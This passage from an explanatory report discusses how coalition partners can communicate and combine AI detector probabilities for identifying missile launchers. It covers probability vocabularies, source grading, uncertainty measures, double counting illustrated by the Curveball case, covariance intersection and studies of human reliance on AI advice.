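| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% |
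| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | No separate term |

A standards catalogue lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive, so the alliance's current ranges may differ.

"Highly likely" means 80–90% to a British analyst and more than 90% in the NATO draft. C's threshold is 90%, so it would strike on a NATO report of "highly likely" but not on a British one. A's threshold is 20%, so if A used the American scale, it would strike trucks that its own analysts correctly called "unlikely" to be launchers. Words can also hide a large error, such as that of the detector that prints "90%" where 67% would be right, because NATO's word for both figures is "likely".

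The British ranges have gaps, so no term covers 52% or 92%. An analyst can round to the nearest term, but software that turns a model's output into words needs a rule for these cases.

The UK government states confidence in words because numbers can make a judgement look too precise when it isn't based on quantitative data. That is reasonable for a judgement about an adversary's intentions, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding a detector's probability, which A can check against a count of past flags.

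Official definitions also help only if readers apply them. Wintle and colleagues tested this in 2019 and concluded that intelligence organisations' methods don't get the people who write intelligence and the people who read it to attach the same meaning to a term. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought the original study had measured agreement too harshly, but they reached the same conclusion when they re-analysed its data with a fairer measure.

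A conversion table at the back of a report probably won't make every partner read probability words the same way. In 2009 Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from climate reports and asked what numbers the probability words stood for. Some readers had no guidance, some could consult a table, and some saw the numbers beside each word in the sentence. The last group gave answers closest to the official meanings.

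Another remedy is to base lists of probability terms on how readers already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such lists in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood them better than the lists of the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. But a coalition working in several languages would presumably need a separate list for each, while it could use the same percentages in all of them.

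"Confidence" causes a different misunderstanding. Intelligence analysts use the word to mean how solid the basis for a judgement is. Britain rates it high, moderate or low after looking at the information, the quality of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. AI engineers, however, often use "confidence" to mean the model's own probability. An officer who reads "90% confidence" beside a flag may think someone has reviewed the evidence and found it strong, so the screen should say "probability".

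### NATO's letters and numbers

NATO grades the evidence behind a report with a letter and a number. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) call this system the Admiralty Code and date its wide use in defence to the 1940s. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number rates the information, from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the source or the information cannot be judged, so they are not the worst grades. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

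Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but a 1968 study by Baker and colleagues found that they mostly picked matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3.

Readers have trouble with the code too. In 1975, Samet gave US Army captains pairs of reports with different codes and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also put a probability on each code. About a third of the time, a captain's probabilities did not support their choice of camp. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked small groups of analysts to judge the same coded information twice. The analysts' answers were less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. Yet reports with conflicting codes are the ones that need the most thought, such as a reliable satellite's report of a launcher where none should be.

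The code fits a shared AI system poorly. A flag depends on a satellite, a detector and sometimes an analyst, and a single letter can't show which of them is weak. A new model version has no record, so it would arguably have to be rated F again. The two error rates in A's assurance file are more useful to C than any letter.

### Chance and ignorance

A detector may give a 67% probability that a truck is a launcher for two different reasons. Its training data may include many trucks seen from the same angle, two-thirds of them launchers. More training images wouldn't change that figure, although a clearer picture of this truck might settle whether it is a launcher. Or the truck may look like nothing in the training data, in which case the figure is close to a guess and more training data would help. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (chance in the case itself) and the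 second epistemic (ignorance).

In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argued that a coalition's AI models, trained on earlier operations, will often lack knowledge of new terrain and an adapting enemy, and that officers will use partners' systems they have had no time to get to know. The paper therefore proposed that a system should give an explanation and a measure of its own ignorance with each output, so that users can adjust their trust case by case. The paper did not test this proposal on anyone.

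One technique it describes, evidential learning, has the model estimate how much evidence there is for each answer. Suppose the detector gives one truck a score of 200 for "launcher" and 100 for "other truck". The probability that it is a launcher is 200 ÷ 300, or 67%, and the 95% range around it runs from about 61% to 72%. For a second truck with scores of 2 and 1, the probability is still 67%, but the range runs from 16% to 99%. C can safely leave the first truck alone, since the whole range for that truck is below C's threshold, but the second needs another look.

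A measure of ignorance can itself be wrong. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates depend heavily on the method's assumptions, and that it is hard even to define a test of whether the estimates are right.

### The camouflage example

Tomsett and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an analyst watching for enemy vehicles through a coalition camera. A model identifies the type of each vehicle in view. The analyst opens the explanation for one vehicle and sees that the model relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle, so suspects a mistake.

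A second vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data. This time the model's output shows high ignorance, so the analyst knows not to trust its answer.

An explanation alone could mislead the analyst about the second vehicle. The model converts each image into a point in an internal space, where images with similar features should lie close together. It has learned what the regions around its training images mean, but an unfamiliar image can land outside them, where its position has no meaning. The explanation method will still highlight part of the image, and if that part happens to be sensible, like the turret, the analyst may become more confident in a guess.

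The ignorance measure has the opposite gap. It might well give no warning about the first vehicle, because the camouflage was familiar and the model had learned the wrong lesson from it. This is a good argument for providing both, but the example is invented, and the paper calls it "somewhat contrived". The example also assumes that the analyst can see the explanation, which C often can't.

### What the research programme built

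*Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* came out of the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS), a research programme sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. It describes the practical result of this work as high-level design requirements and a framework for building and testing military AI.

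The programme studied which explanations people like. For images, audio and sensor data, they preferred to see similar examples. For text, they preferred LIME, a method that can highlight the words that most influenced the answer. But people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them spot mistakes.

*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) presents working software called the Situational Understanding Explorer. It shows a map of a city with sensors belonging to different countries, and flags show who owns each one. Coloured circles mark events, from red for a strong belief that something significant is happening to yellow for a weak belief. In one example, the system detects a shooting from video and sound, highlights the gunman, and selects the video as the more important evidence.

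Two demonstrations, using recordings from live exercises, showed that the platform's parts worked together. When the paper appeared, the team had only planned its experiments on whether the explanations helped people in newly formed coalition teams.

### What experiments have found

In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Those who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Tomsett and colleagues cite this among findings that explanations can make people trust decision aids too much, and say the effect seems to carry over to AI. One plausible reason is that errors seem under control when people know their cause.

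The timing of the display can also matter. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites a 2022 finding that people missed fewer targets when the computer's markings appeared only after they had searched the image themselves. It also reports that people make somewhat different decisions depending on whether they see the same uncertainty as a number or a picture. A and C could therefore disagree about a truck only because A's screen shows a shaded map and C's shows a percentage. The paper describes displays of AI uncertainty as promising but concludes that it may be too soon to say whether they produce well-calibrated trust.

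A more recent experiment tested whether telling people about a model's limits improves their judgement of it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 members of the British public 15 predictions from a model for detecting skin cancer. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a map of the pixels that mattered most and a "reliability score", which was low when the image was unlike the training data. In one case the cancer score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11.

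Before they started, participants saw one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The last had both and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

The choice of examples made little difference. People who had seen examples of the model's limits rated individual predictions differently from those who had seen no examples, but the calibration of their trust differed significantly on only three of the six performance measures that the researchers compared trust with. Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

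The particular cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the introductions explained only another 3%. Part of that gap comes from the method, because most of the performance measures changed with the cases. In the raw trust ratings, the cases explained 6% of the variation and the introductions 5%.

Every participant saw the reliability score, so the experiment couldn't show what difference it made and doesn't establish that unfamiliarity warnings fail. Participants also rated their trust but never had to act on a prediction. Still, the results suggest that A shouldn't expect much from a list of limitations that C's officers read once during an introduction. It makes more sense to put the relevant warning beside each flag.

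### When the explanation reveals the source

Explanations are harder to share in a coalition than in a hospital. A box drawn on A's radar image reveals how sharp the image is. Even a written explanation such as "four clamps on the tube" can reveal how small an object the satellite can pick out. Explanation by example, the type DAIS found people preferred for images, may be the hardest to release, because the similar images it displays could be secret training images.

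A could draw the box on a generic outline of a truck, or find similar examples in commercial photographs. C would then learn which feature mattered without seeing the original image. But C would have to trust that A's substitute shows the feature the detector used.

A more systematic option is to provide explanations in layers. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) proposed packaging three layers of explanation together, so that each recipient can open the ones they need. The layers were meant for people with different roles, such as operators and auditors, and the last column of this table adapts the idea to partners with different clearances.

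| Layer | Purpose | For the flagged truck | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Ties the explanation to what happened inside the model | Highlighted pixels on the radar image | A |
| Justification | Gives the reason for the output | "The shape at the rear resembles a launch tube" | A and B |
| Assurance | Gives grounds for confidence that the system does the right thing | "The system also considered a crane" | A, B and C |

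The weakness of this arrangement is that C gets the most reassuring layer and the least evidence. It might be better to give C no explanation than to tell it that the system considered a crane, when C cannot check whether the system did so properly.

### Whether partners told different things can still agree

Partners can reach compatible judgements without identical explanations, but A has to pass on what its extra evidence implies. Suppose the system gives each of 100 trucks a 67% chance of being a launcher, and 67 of them are. A's analysts look at the boxes and see that 65 surround something like a launch tube. Of those 65 trucks, 63 (97%) are launchers. The other 35 boxes seem to surround a crane, and only four of those trucks (11%) are launchers.

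C sees no boxes and gives every truck a 67% chance of being a launcher. A gives some trucks 97% and others 11%. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree about every truck. C's threshold is 90%, so it would strike none of them and miss 67 launchers. If A sent its revised probabilities without the images, C would strike the 65 likelier trucks. It would hit two ordinary trucks and miss four launchers. C counts a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, so its weighted error total would drop from 67 to 22.

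A can use the same arithmetic to check whether withholding evidence has misled C, without showing C any of that evidence. Across all the flags C receives, A's revised probabilities should average 67%, the figure C was given. If they average 50%, C is systematically overconfident because of something A knows and hasn't passed on.

Nobody seems to have tested whether real officers who see different explanations stay compatible in this way. In a simple experiment, researchers would give officers from several countries different versions of the same assessments and compare the probabilities they report. They should compare the officers' decisions separately, because officers may have different thresholds for acting.

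### A label for the flagged truck

Each shared assessment could include a short label that gives every partner the same basic facts. No experiment has tested the label suggested here, which shows what A might send C about the flagged truck, assuming the truck is in open desert like that in A's test.

| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Missile launcher |
| Probability | 67%, if one truck in ten in the area is a launcher |
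| Range | 58% to 74%, based on 135 flags in A's test |
| Source types | One overhead image from today, with no second source |
| Unfamiliarity warning | None; the image resembles the training data |
| Tested uses | Pointing analysts to trucks in open desert; not tested for strikes, and does badly in forest |
| Model version | 3, the version A tested |
| Withheld | The image, the sensor's name, the exact position and the explanation box; no analyst has checked the image |

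The probability is the corrected figure, not the "90%" that the system prints. The assumption about how common launchers are has to appear beside it, because the same flag would be right only 27% of the time in C's own sector, where launchers are rarer. The range covers only chance variation in a test of limited size. If the unfamiliarity warning were on, A should remove the range, since its test would provide very little evidence about such an image.

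The last row matters most to C, which can't see the box but now knows that it exists and that no one has looked at it. If the existence of some evidence is secret, A can leave that evidence off the list and still use it to set the probability.

An officer with hundreds of flags to review won't read eight rows for each. The tested uses and model version stay the same from flag to flag, so the screen can show them once and then list only the rows that change.

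For this truck, the whole range is below C's threshold of 90%, so C shouldn't strike. It can send a drone, or ask A to have an analyst look at the box. In the example of the 100 flags, the new label would then show either 97% or 11%.

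## Combining the machine's assessment with national intelligence

A's label gives C the system's assessment of the truck, but C may know things the system doesn't, such as what an informant in the next village saw that morning. This information should change C's probability only to the extent that the system hasn't already used it, which can be hard to find out. The evidence on how people handle this problem comes from civilian medicine, and the methods for combining estimates when their overlap is unknown come from engineering. The one real case of intelligence sharing in this section, Curveball, predates shared AI.

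### Adding a national report to the flag

In A's test area, a flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by 18 and brings them to 2 to 1. This multiplier is the flag's likelihood ratio. Any further evidence that is independent of the flag multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio.

| What C has besides the flag | Ratio it adds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2 to 1 | 67% |
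| An informant saw the truck unloading timber | 1/4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A report describes a launch tube on the truck | 6 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The same report, based on the image the detector used | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The timber report halves the probability from 67% to 33% but changes nobody's decision about striking. C would have held back at 67% anyway, and A, whose threshold is 20%, would still strike at 33%. The launch tube report raises the probability above C's threshold of 90%, so that is the report C should examine closely.

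C will rarely know a report's exact ratio, but it can estimate one from the source's record by counting how often similar reports turned out to concern launchers and how often ordinary trucks. The estimate need not be very precise, because the odds are already 2 to 1 and any independent report with a ratio above 4.5 raises the probability above 90%.

### When the report and the flag overlap

The launch tube report may come from an allied analyst who looked at the same radar image as the detector. If the analyst saw only what the detector had already picked up, the report adds no information and the right figure is still 67%. An officer who multiplied by 6 anyway would be counting the same image twice and would order a strike because of that error.

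Overlap can also be partial. C needs the report's ratio among trucks that the system has already flagged, which in A's test were 90 launchers and 45 others. Suppose such reports turn up for 60% of all launchers and 10% of all other trucks, which gives the ratio of 6. If the trucks that the detector mistakes for launchers are also more likely to mislead the analyst, the report might turn up for 54 of the 90 flagged launchers and 9 of the 45 other flagged trucks. Its ratio is then 3, and the probability that a flagged truck with such a report is a launcher is 86%, just too low for C.

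Two reports can share a mistake without sharing a source. A good wooden decoy will fool both a satellite and a villager.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones that track objects at sea, lists several causes of hidden overlap: shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common models and relayed information. All can occur in a coalition. A's assumption that one truck in ten is a launcher may rest partly on C's own report that a missile unit has moved in. If C then raised the base rate again because of that report, it would count the report twice. Relaying may be even harder to notice. C tells B what its informant saw, B enters it in the shared system, the system's probability goes up, and C's headquarters takes the higher figure as confirmation of its informant.

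The opposite mistake is to assume that the system already has all the relevant information, and so ignore a good informant. For C this mistake is much less harmful. C counts a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, so striking when the true probability is 67% is about ten times as bad, on average, as holding back when it is 92%. If C thinks the launch tube report is either fully independent or fully redundant, it should be more than 91% sure that the report is independent before it strikes.

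### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies treated one man's story as if several sources supported it. An Iraqi asylum seeker code-named Curveball had told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The BND passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

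The Americans had few ways to check Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the public record, including part of the Silberman-Robb Commission's official inquiry. The BND refused to let the CIA interview Curveball or read the original transcripts, and only one American met him before the war. His words had been translated from English and Arabic into German and then back into English. The defence agency's collectors saw themselves as a conduit and left analysts to decide whether he was credible.

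American assessments still became firmer. A December 2000 assessment attributed the claim to "a single source" and described it as unconfirmed. In their joint estimate of October 2002, the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and they attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people had supplied one each. The Americans had already identified one of the three as a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report. Another later recanted. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account.

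Repeated reports can badly distort a calculation. If each of 100 reports had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which is very weak evidence, an analyst who treated them as independent would turn odds of 1 to 9 into about 1,500 to 1.

Support from other countries was not independent either. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 noted that several intelligence services had met in 2001 and judged the core of the reporting reliable, but they were all judging the same man's story. Contrary evidence had little effect. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories supposedly used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. This explanation was possible, but it let analysts treat the images as if they had a likelihood ratio of 1, which would mean they were not evidence either way.

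Accounts still differ on what the Germans said. Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. According to Prados, the CIA's European division chief said that a German representative had privately voiced doubts in autumn 2002, while the CIA's director, George Tenet, denied that anyone had told him. A receiving partner can therefore get an official endorsement and a private warning about the same source, and the warning may reach fewer of its officials.

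After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of the mobile factories, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting fabricated. Avoiding the double counting would have shown policymakers how little evidence they had, but it would not have revealed that he was lying.

### Showing a common origin without naming the source

A could show which reports share a source by giving each source a random code. If the radar image has the code Q4, the detector's flag and any analyst's report based on that image would have it too. C would see the matching codes and know not to multiply the reports' weights as if they were independent evidence, but would learn nothing about the satellite. Separate codes for the sensor, the image and the model would show what the reports have in common. Under this system, Curveball's 100 reports would all have had the same source code.

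*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes, in general terms, AI systems that show where information came from and track who knows what, so that team members can find the right expert. The review doesn't test codes like these, and a coalition would have to solve several problems first.

Two countries may run the same informant without knowing it and give him different codes. Someone both countries trust would have to compare their lists to find the match. Codes can also reveal information about sources. If Q4, the code for a satellite, appears at regular intervals, an enemy who obtains the reports may work out the satellite's orbit. Similarly, 100 reports with the same code could help an enemy identify a human source. A could reduce this risk by changing the codes often and answering questions about particular pairs,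 such as "Does this report share a source with this flag?"

Even a perfect set of codes would show only that two reports overlap, not how much. Different codes would not prove that the reports are independent, because they would not reveal the wooden decoy. If the codes match for the launch tube report, the probability is probably between 67% and 92%. C's threshold lies within that range, so C should ask A for the combined figure or send a drone.

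### Merging estimates when nobody knows the overlap

Engineers who merge measurements from several sensors often can't trace the overlap. A common solution is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised in the 1990s. It works on quantities such as a truck's position and needs only each partner's estimate and its variance (the square of the typical error), so neither partner has to reveal a source.

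If A and C have estimates *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>C</sub> with variances *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>C</sub>, the merged variance *P* and estimate *x* are:

*1/P = ω/P*<sub>A</sub> *+ (1 − ω)/P*<sub>C</sub>

*x = P × [ω x*<sub>A</sub>*/P*<sub>A</sub> *+ (1 − ω) x*<sub>C</sub>*/P*<sub>C</sub>*]*

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises choosing it to minimize the merged uncertainty. The usual formula for independent estimates is the same, but with both weights, *ω* and 1 − *ω*, set to 1.

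Suppose A puts the truck at kilometre 10 of a road and C puts it at kilometre 11, each with a typical error of 2 kilometres, or a variance of 4. With equal weights, both formulas give kilometre 10.5. The formula that assumes independent errors gives a variance of 2, or a typical error of 1.4 kilometres. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 4. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that this method does not report a gain in precision when the relationship between the errors is unknown.

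The true variance of the merged estimate is 2 if the two errors are unrelated, 3 if their correlation is 0.5, and nearly 4 if they are almost the same. Covariance intersection therefore never overstates the precision, a property that *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls conservativeness. This guarantee depends on accurate error figures for the inputs, so if A understates its typical error, the merged estimate will also appear more precise than it is.

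Partners can still gain when they are precise about different things. Suppose A's typical error is 1 kilometre east to west and 4 kilometres north to south, and C's is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 1.4 kilometres in both directions, which makes the area of uncertainty less than half as large as either partner's alone. The independent formula gives just under 1 kilometre in both directions, which halves that area.

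If the estimates really were independent, this caution would make C's drone search twice the area it needed to. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the results as pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use whatever is independent.

The merged estimate can be more precise when partners know that some of their errors are independent. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines a version of covariance intersection that separates these errors from those that may be related. If half of each partner's variance of 4 is known to be independent, the merged variance in the road example is 3 instead of 4. Partners could identify independent errors by using source codes to see which inputs they don't share.

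Covariance intersection doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no question such as whether the truck is a launcher. A similarly cautious rule is to count only the stronger of two pieces of supporting evidence that may overlap. C would keep the flag's ratio of 18, drop the report's 6, and stay at 67%.

### How people combine their own information with AI advice

Human judgement adds further errors to these calculations. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

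The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so this private information had some value.

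Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only have made it less helpful, but ignoring the overlap between its evidence and one's own can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an officer studies the truck's image and puts the chance that it is a launcher at 60%, and the system then gives 30% from the same image. Since only one truck in ten is a launcher, 30% looks like evidence in favour, and an officer who treated it as independent would go up to 85%. But a second reading of the same image that gives only 30% is usually a reason to lower the estimate. Radiologists made this kind of mistake, raising their estimates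 after middling AI predictions that should have lowered them.

A natural remedy is to tell people about the overlap. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this with 372 Danish family doctors, who judged whether hypothetical patients had a urinary infection. In one part of the experiment, the doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Half learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and every decision screen reminded them of this. The other half learned that the two results were independent.

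The reminder made almost no difference. Doctors who knew about the overlap should have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less than the others, but both groups changed them by about the same amount. In a separate comparison, adding a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions. Fewer than 30% of the doctors thought they could interpret the dipstick better than the AI, so most did not have that reason to count it again.

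The same doctors also sometimes trusted the AI too little. When they saw only one result, they changed their estimates 41% less if it came from the AI than if it came from an equally accurate dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. A staff that measured only average trust might miss both errors, because they can cancel out in the average.

These were single encounters with invented patients, and the doctors never learned whether they were right. Officers who get regular feedback may do better. Still, showing a matching source code beside a flag may well fail, as the reminder did. It would be safer for the system to calculate the figure and show that it is 67% with or without the report.

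Huang and colleagues suggest two designs. An AI tool could combine all the information and hide the separate parts, but more than 75% of the doctors wanted to see the dipstick result. Alternatively, it could supply only information that its users lack. The second design suits a coalition better because, if the detector used only A's imagery, C could add its informants' reports with much less risk of counting them twice.

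A more drastic answer is to stop people from combining the two judgements. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training corrects the errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported on an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argued for separate roles. Rajpurkar co-wrote the radiologist study, so the editorial is not independent support for it.

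A person or a program then has to decide who assesses each case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this requires knowing the cases where the person and the model each do better, and that they can't be known when the person relies on information the system can't observe. Coalition members hold a lot of such information. For example, software that decides whether A's detector or C's analysts should assess a truck can't account for C's informant beside the road.

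A standard formula for combining a person's answer with a model's assumes that the two are independent given the truth. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this assumption breaks down as the model approaches perfect predictions, and that the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated. A better detector would therefore not remove the need to track overlap between the two sources.

### Telling the system what people know

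A partner could give its private information to the system instead of adding it to the system's output. Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, proposed a two-way exchange. "Explainability" lets the system show people why it reached a conclusion, and "tellability" lets people supply local knowledge without retraining the model, which there is no time to do in a fast-moving operation.

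The researchers built an experimental tool, Cogni-Sketch, in which people and software share a diagram of linked facts. In one example, a user connects a British camera at a nightclub to a model that recognises human activities. The model, trained on general video, keeps labelling activity there as "shotput" and "hammer throw". The user marks these labels as normal for that camera, so later stages of the analysis ignore them. In another example, a user defines a bomb attack as a combination of sounds, such as an explosion and a siren, within limits of time and place. With permission, partners can share the definition.

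This would let C contribute what it knows about its own sector, but one partner's correction can mislead another. If a brawl at the nightclub also registers as "hammer throw", one user's setting will cause everyone who relies on the output to miss it. Once C has told the system what its informant saw, later assessments may include that report, so C must stop adding it separately. Each contribution therefore needs a code identifying its source and a record of which outputs used it.

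Braines and colleagues planned to test the idea with online volunteers and intelligence analysts, but the paper reports no results. It also does not resolve how to display several kinds of uncertainty, including doubts about the partner that supplies a feed, without overloading the decision-maker.

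## Preparing people and measuring how they rely on the system

The Danish doctors knew that the AI had already used the dipstick result, yet on average they counted it again. An accurate label therefore doesn't guarantee that officers will use an assessment well, so a coalition has to test how they use it. Most of the evidence on this comes from civilians. One experiment tested future American officers, and a series of US Air Force trials included Canadian and British operators, but the published accounts of those trials contain little about reliance.

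### A test of 100 trucks

To measure reliance, a tester records the officer's own judgement of a case, shows the system's assessment, and then records the final judgement. The tester must also know the right answer. Suppose an officer judges 100 trucks this way, deciding whether each is a launcher:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Officer wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

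Working alone on 100 cases, the officer would get 70 right and the machine 80. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6, so reliance matters only in the 38 cases where just one is right. The officer should switch to the machine's answer in the 24 cases where only the machine is right, and does so in 18. In the other 14, the officer should keep the original answer, but does so in only 7. The final score is 56 + 18 + 7 = 81, compared with 94 for ideal reliance.

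The machine improved the officer's score by 11 points, but the two together beat the machine alone by only one point. That gain could easily be luck, since the officer correctly held firm 7 times and wrongly failed to switch 6 times. The rates are also imprecise. The 95% interval is about 55% to 88% for 18 correct switches out of 24, and 27% to 73% for holding firm correctly 7 times out of 14. A real test needs more cases or more officers.

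Counting how often the officer's final answer matches the machine's (here, 87 times out of 100) is quicker, but it doesn't show whether the officer followed the machine in the right cases. With the same 87% agreement, the officer could have scored anywhere from 67 to 93.

Asking officers how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring how they rely on it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public. The groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. A person's attitude to AI also did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

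### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

An officer can lose points by following the machine too often or too rarely, or by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate these losses. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the machine's answer when it differs from their own. The officer in the example did this in 25 of 38 disagreements (66%), while the ideal was 24 (63%).

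The method then compares four scores:

- **80**, the baseline, from always using whichever of the two is better alone;
- **94**, the benchmark, from choosing the better answer every time;
- **93**, the best possible score for someone who follows the machine in exactly 25 disagreements;
- **81**, the officer's actual score.

Good teamwork could add at most 14 points to the baseline. The loss from relying on the machine too much is (94 − 93) ÷ 14, or 7% of that potential gain. The loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is (93 − 81) ÷ 14, or 86%. A commander who noticed that the officer had followed seven wrong assessments might order everyone to trust the machine less, but that would address the smaller loss. To reduce the larger one, the officer needs help recognising which assessments are wrong.

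The benchmark of 94 may be unfairly high, because it assumes that someone could work out who was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound, and calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Suppose C's officers know only whether each truck is in desert or forest. The machine is right in 20 of the 26 disagreements in desert, and the officer is right in 8 of the 12 in forest. The officers' best rule is to follow the machine in desert and keep their own answer in forest, which scores 56 + 20 + 8 = 84. An officer who scores 81 is 13 points below the first benchmark but only 3 below this one.

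Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse earlier experiments, and some of the results looked different. In one experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

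In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even ideal use of their judgement would barely have raised the score, so the experiment could hardly have shown good teamwork. Before a test, a coalition should check that its officers are sometimes right when the machine is wrong.

C could calculate the same losses using a score other than the number of right answers. For example, it could count each false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, as it does when setting its threshold.

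### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

The officer in the example did slightly better than the machine, which most real teams fail to do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

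The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team beat both by 0.46, and when the AI did, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One group of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

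Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict results in a particular headquarters. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation that other features of those experiments may explain.

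If detectors keep improving, an officer who reviews every flag may increasingly make the results worse. Like the radiologist study, this is an argument for separate roles, with officers concentrating on trucks they have their own information about. It isn't a sufficient reason to remove the officer, who may be legally responsible for the strike and may know what an informant saw.

### Nine countries and a military academy

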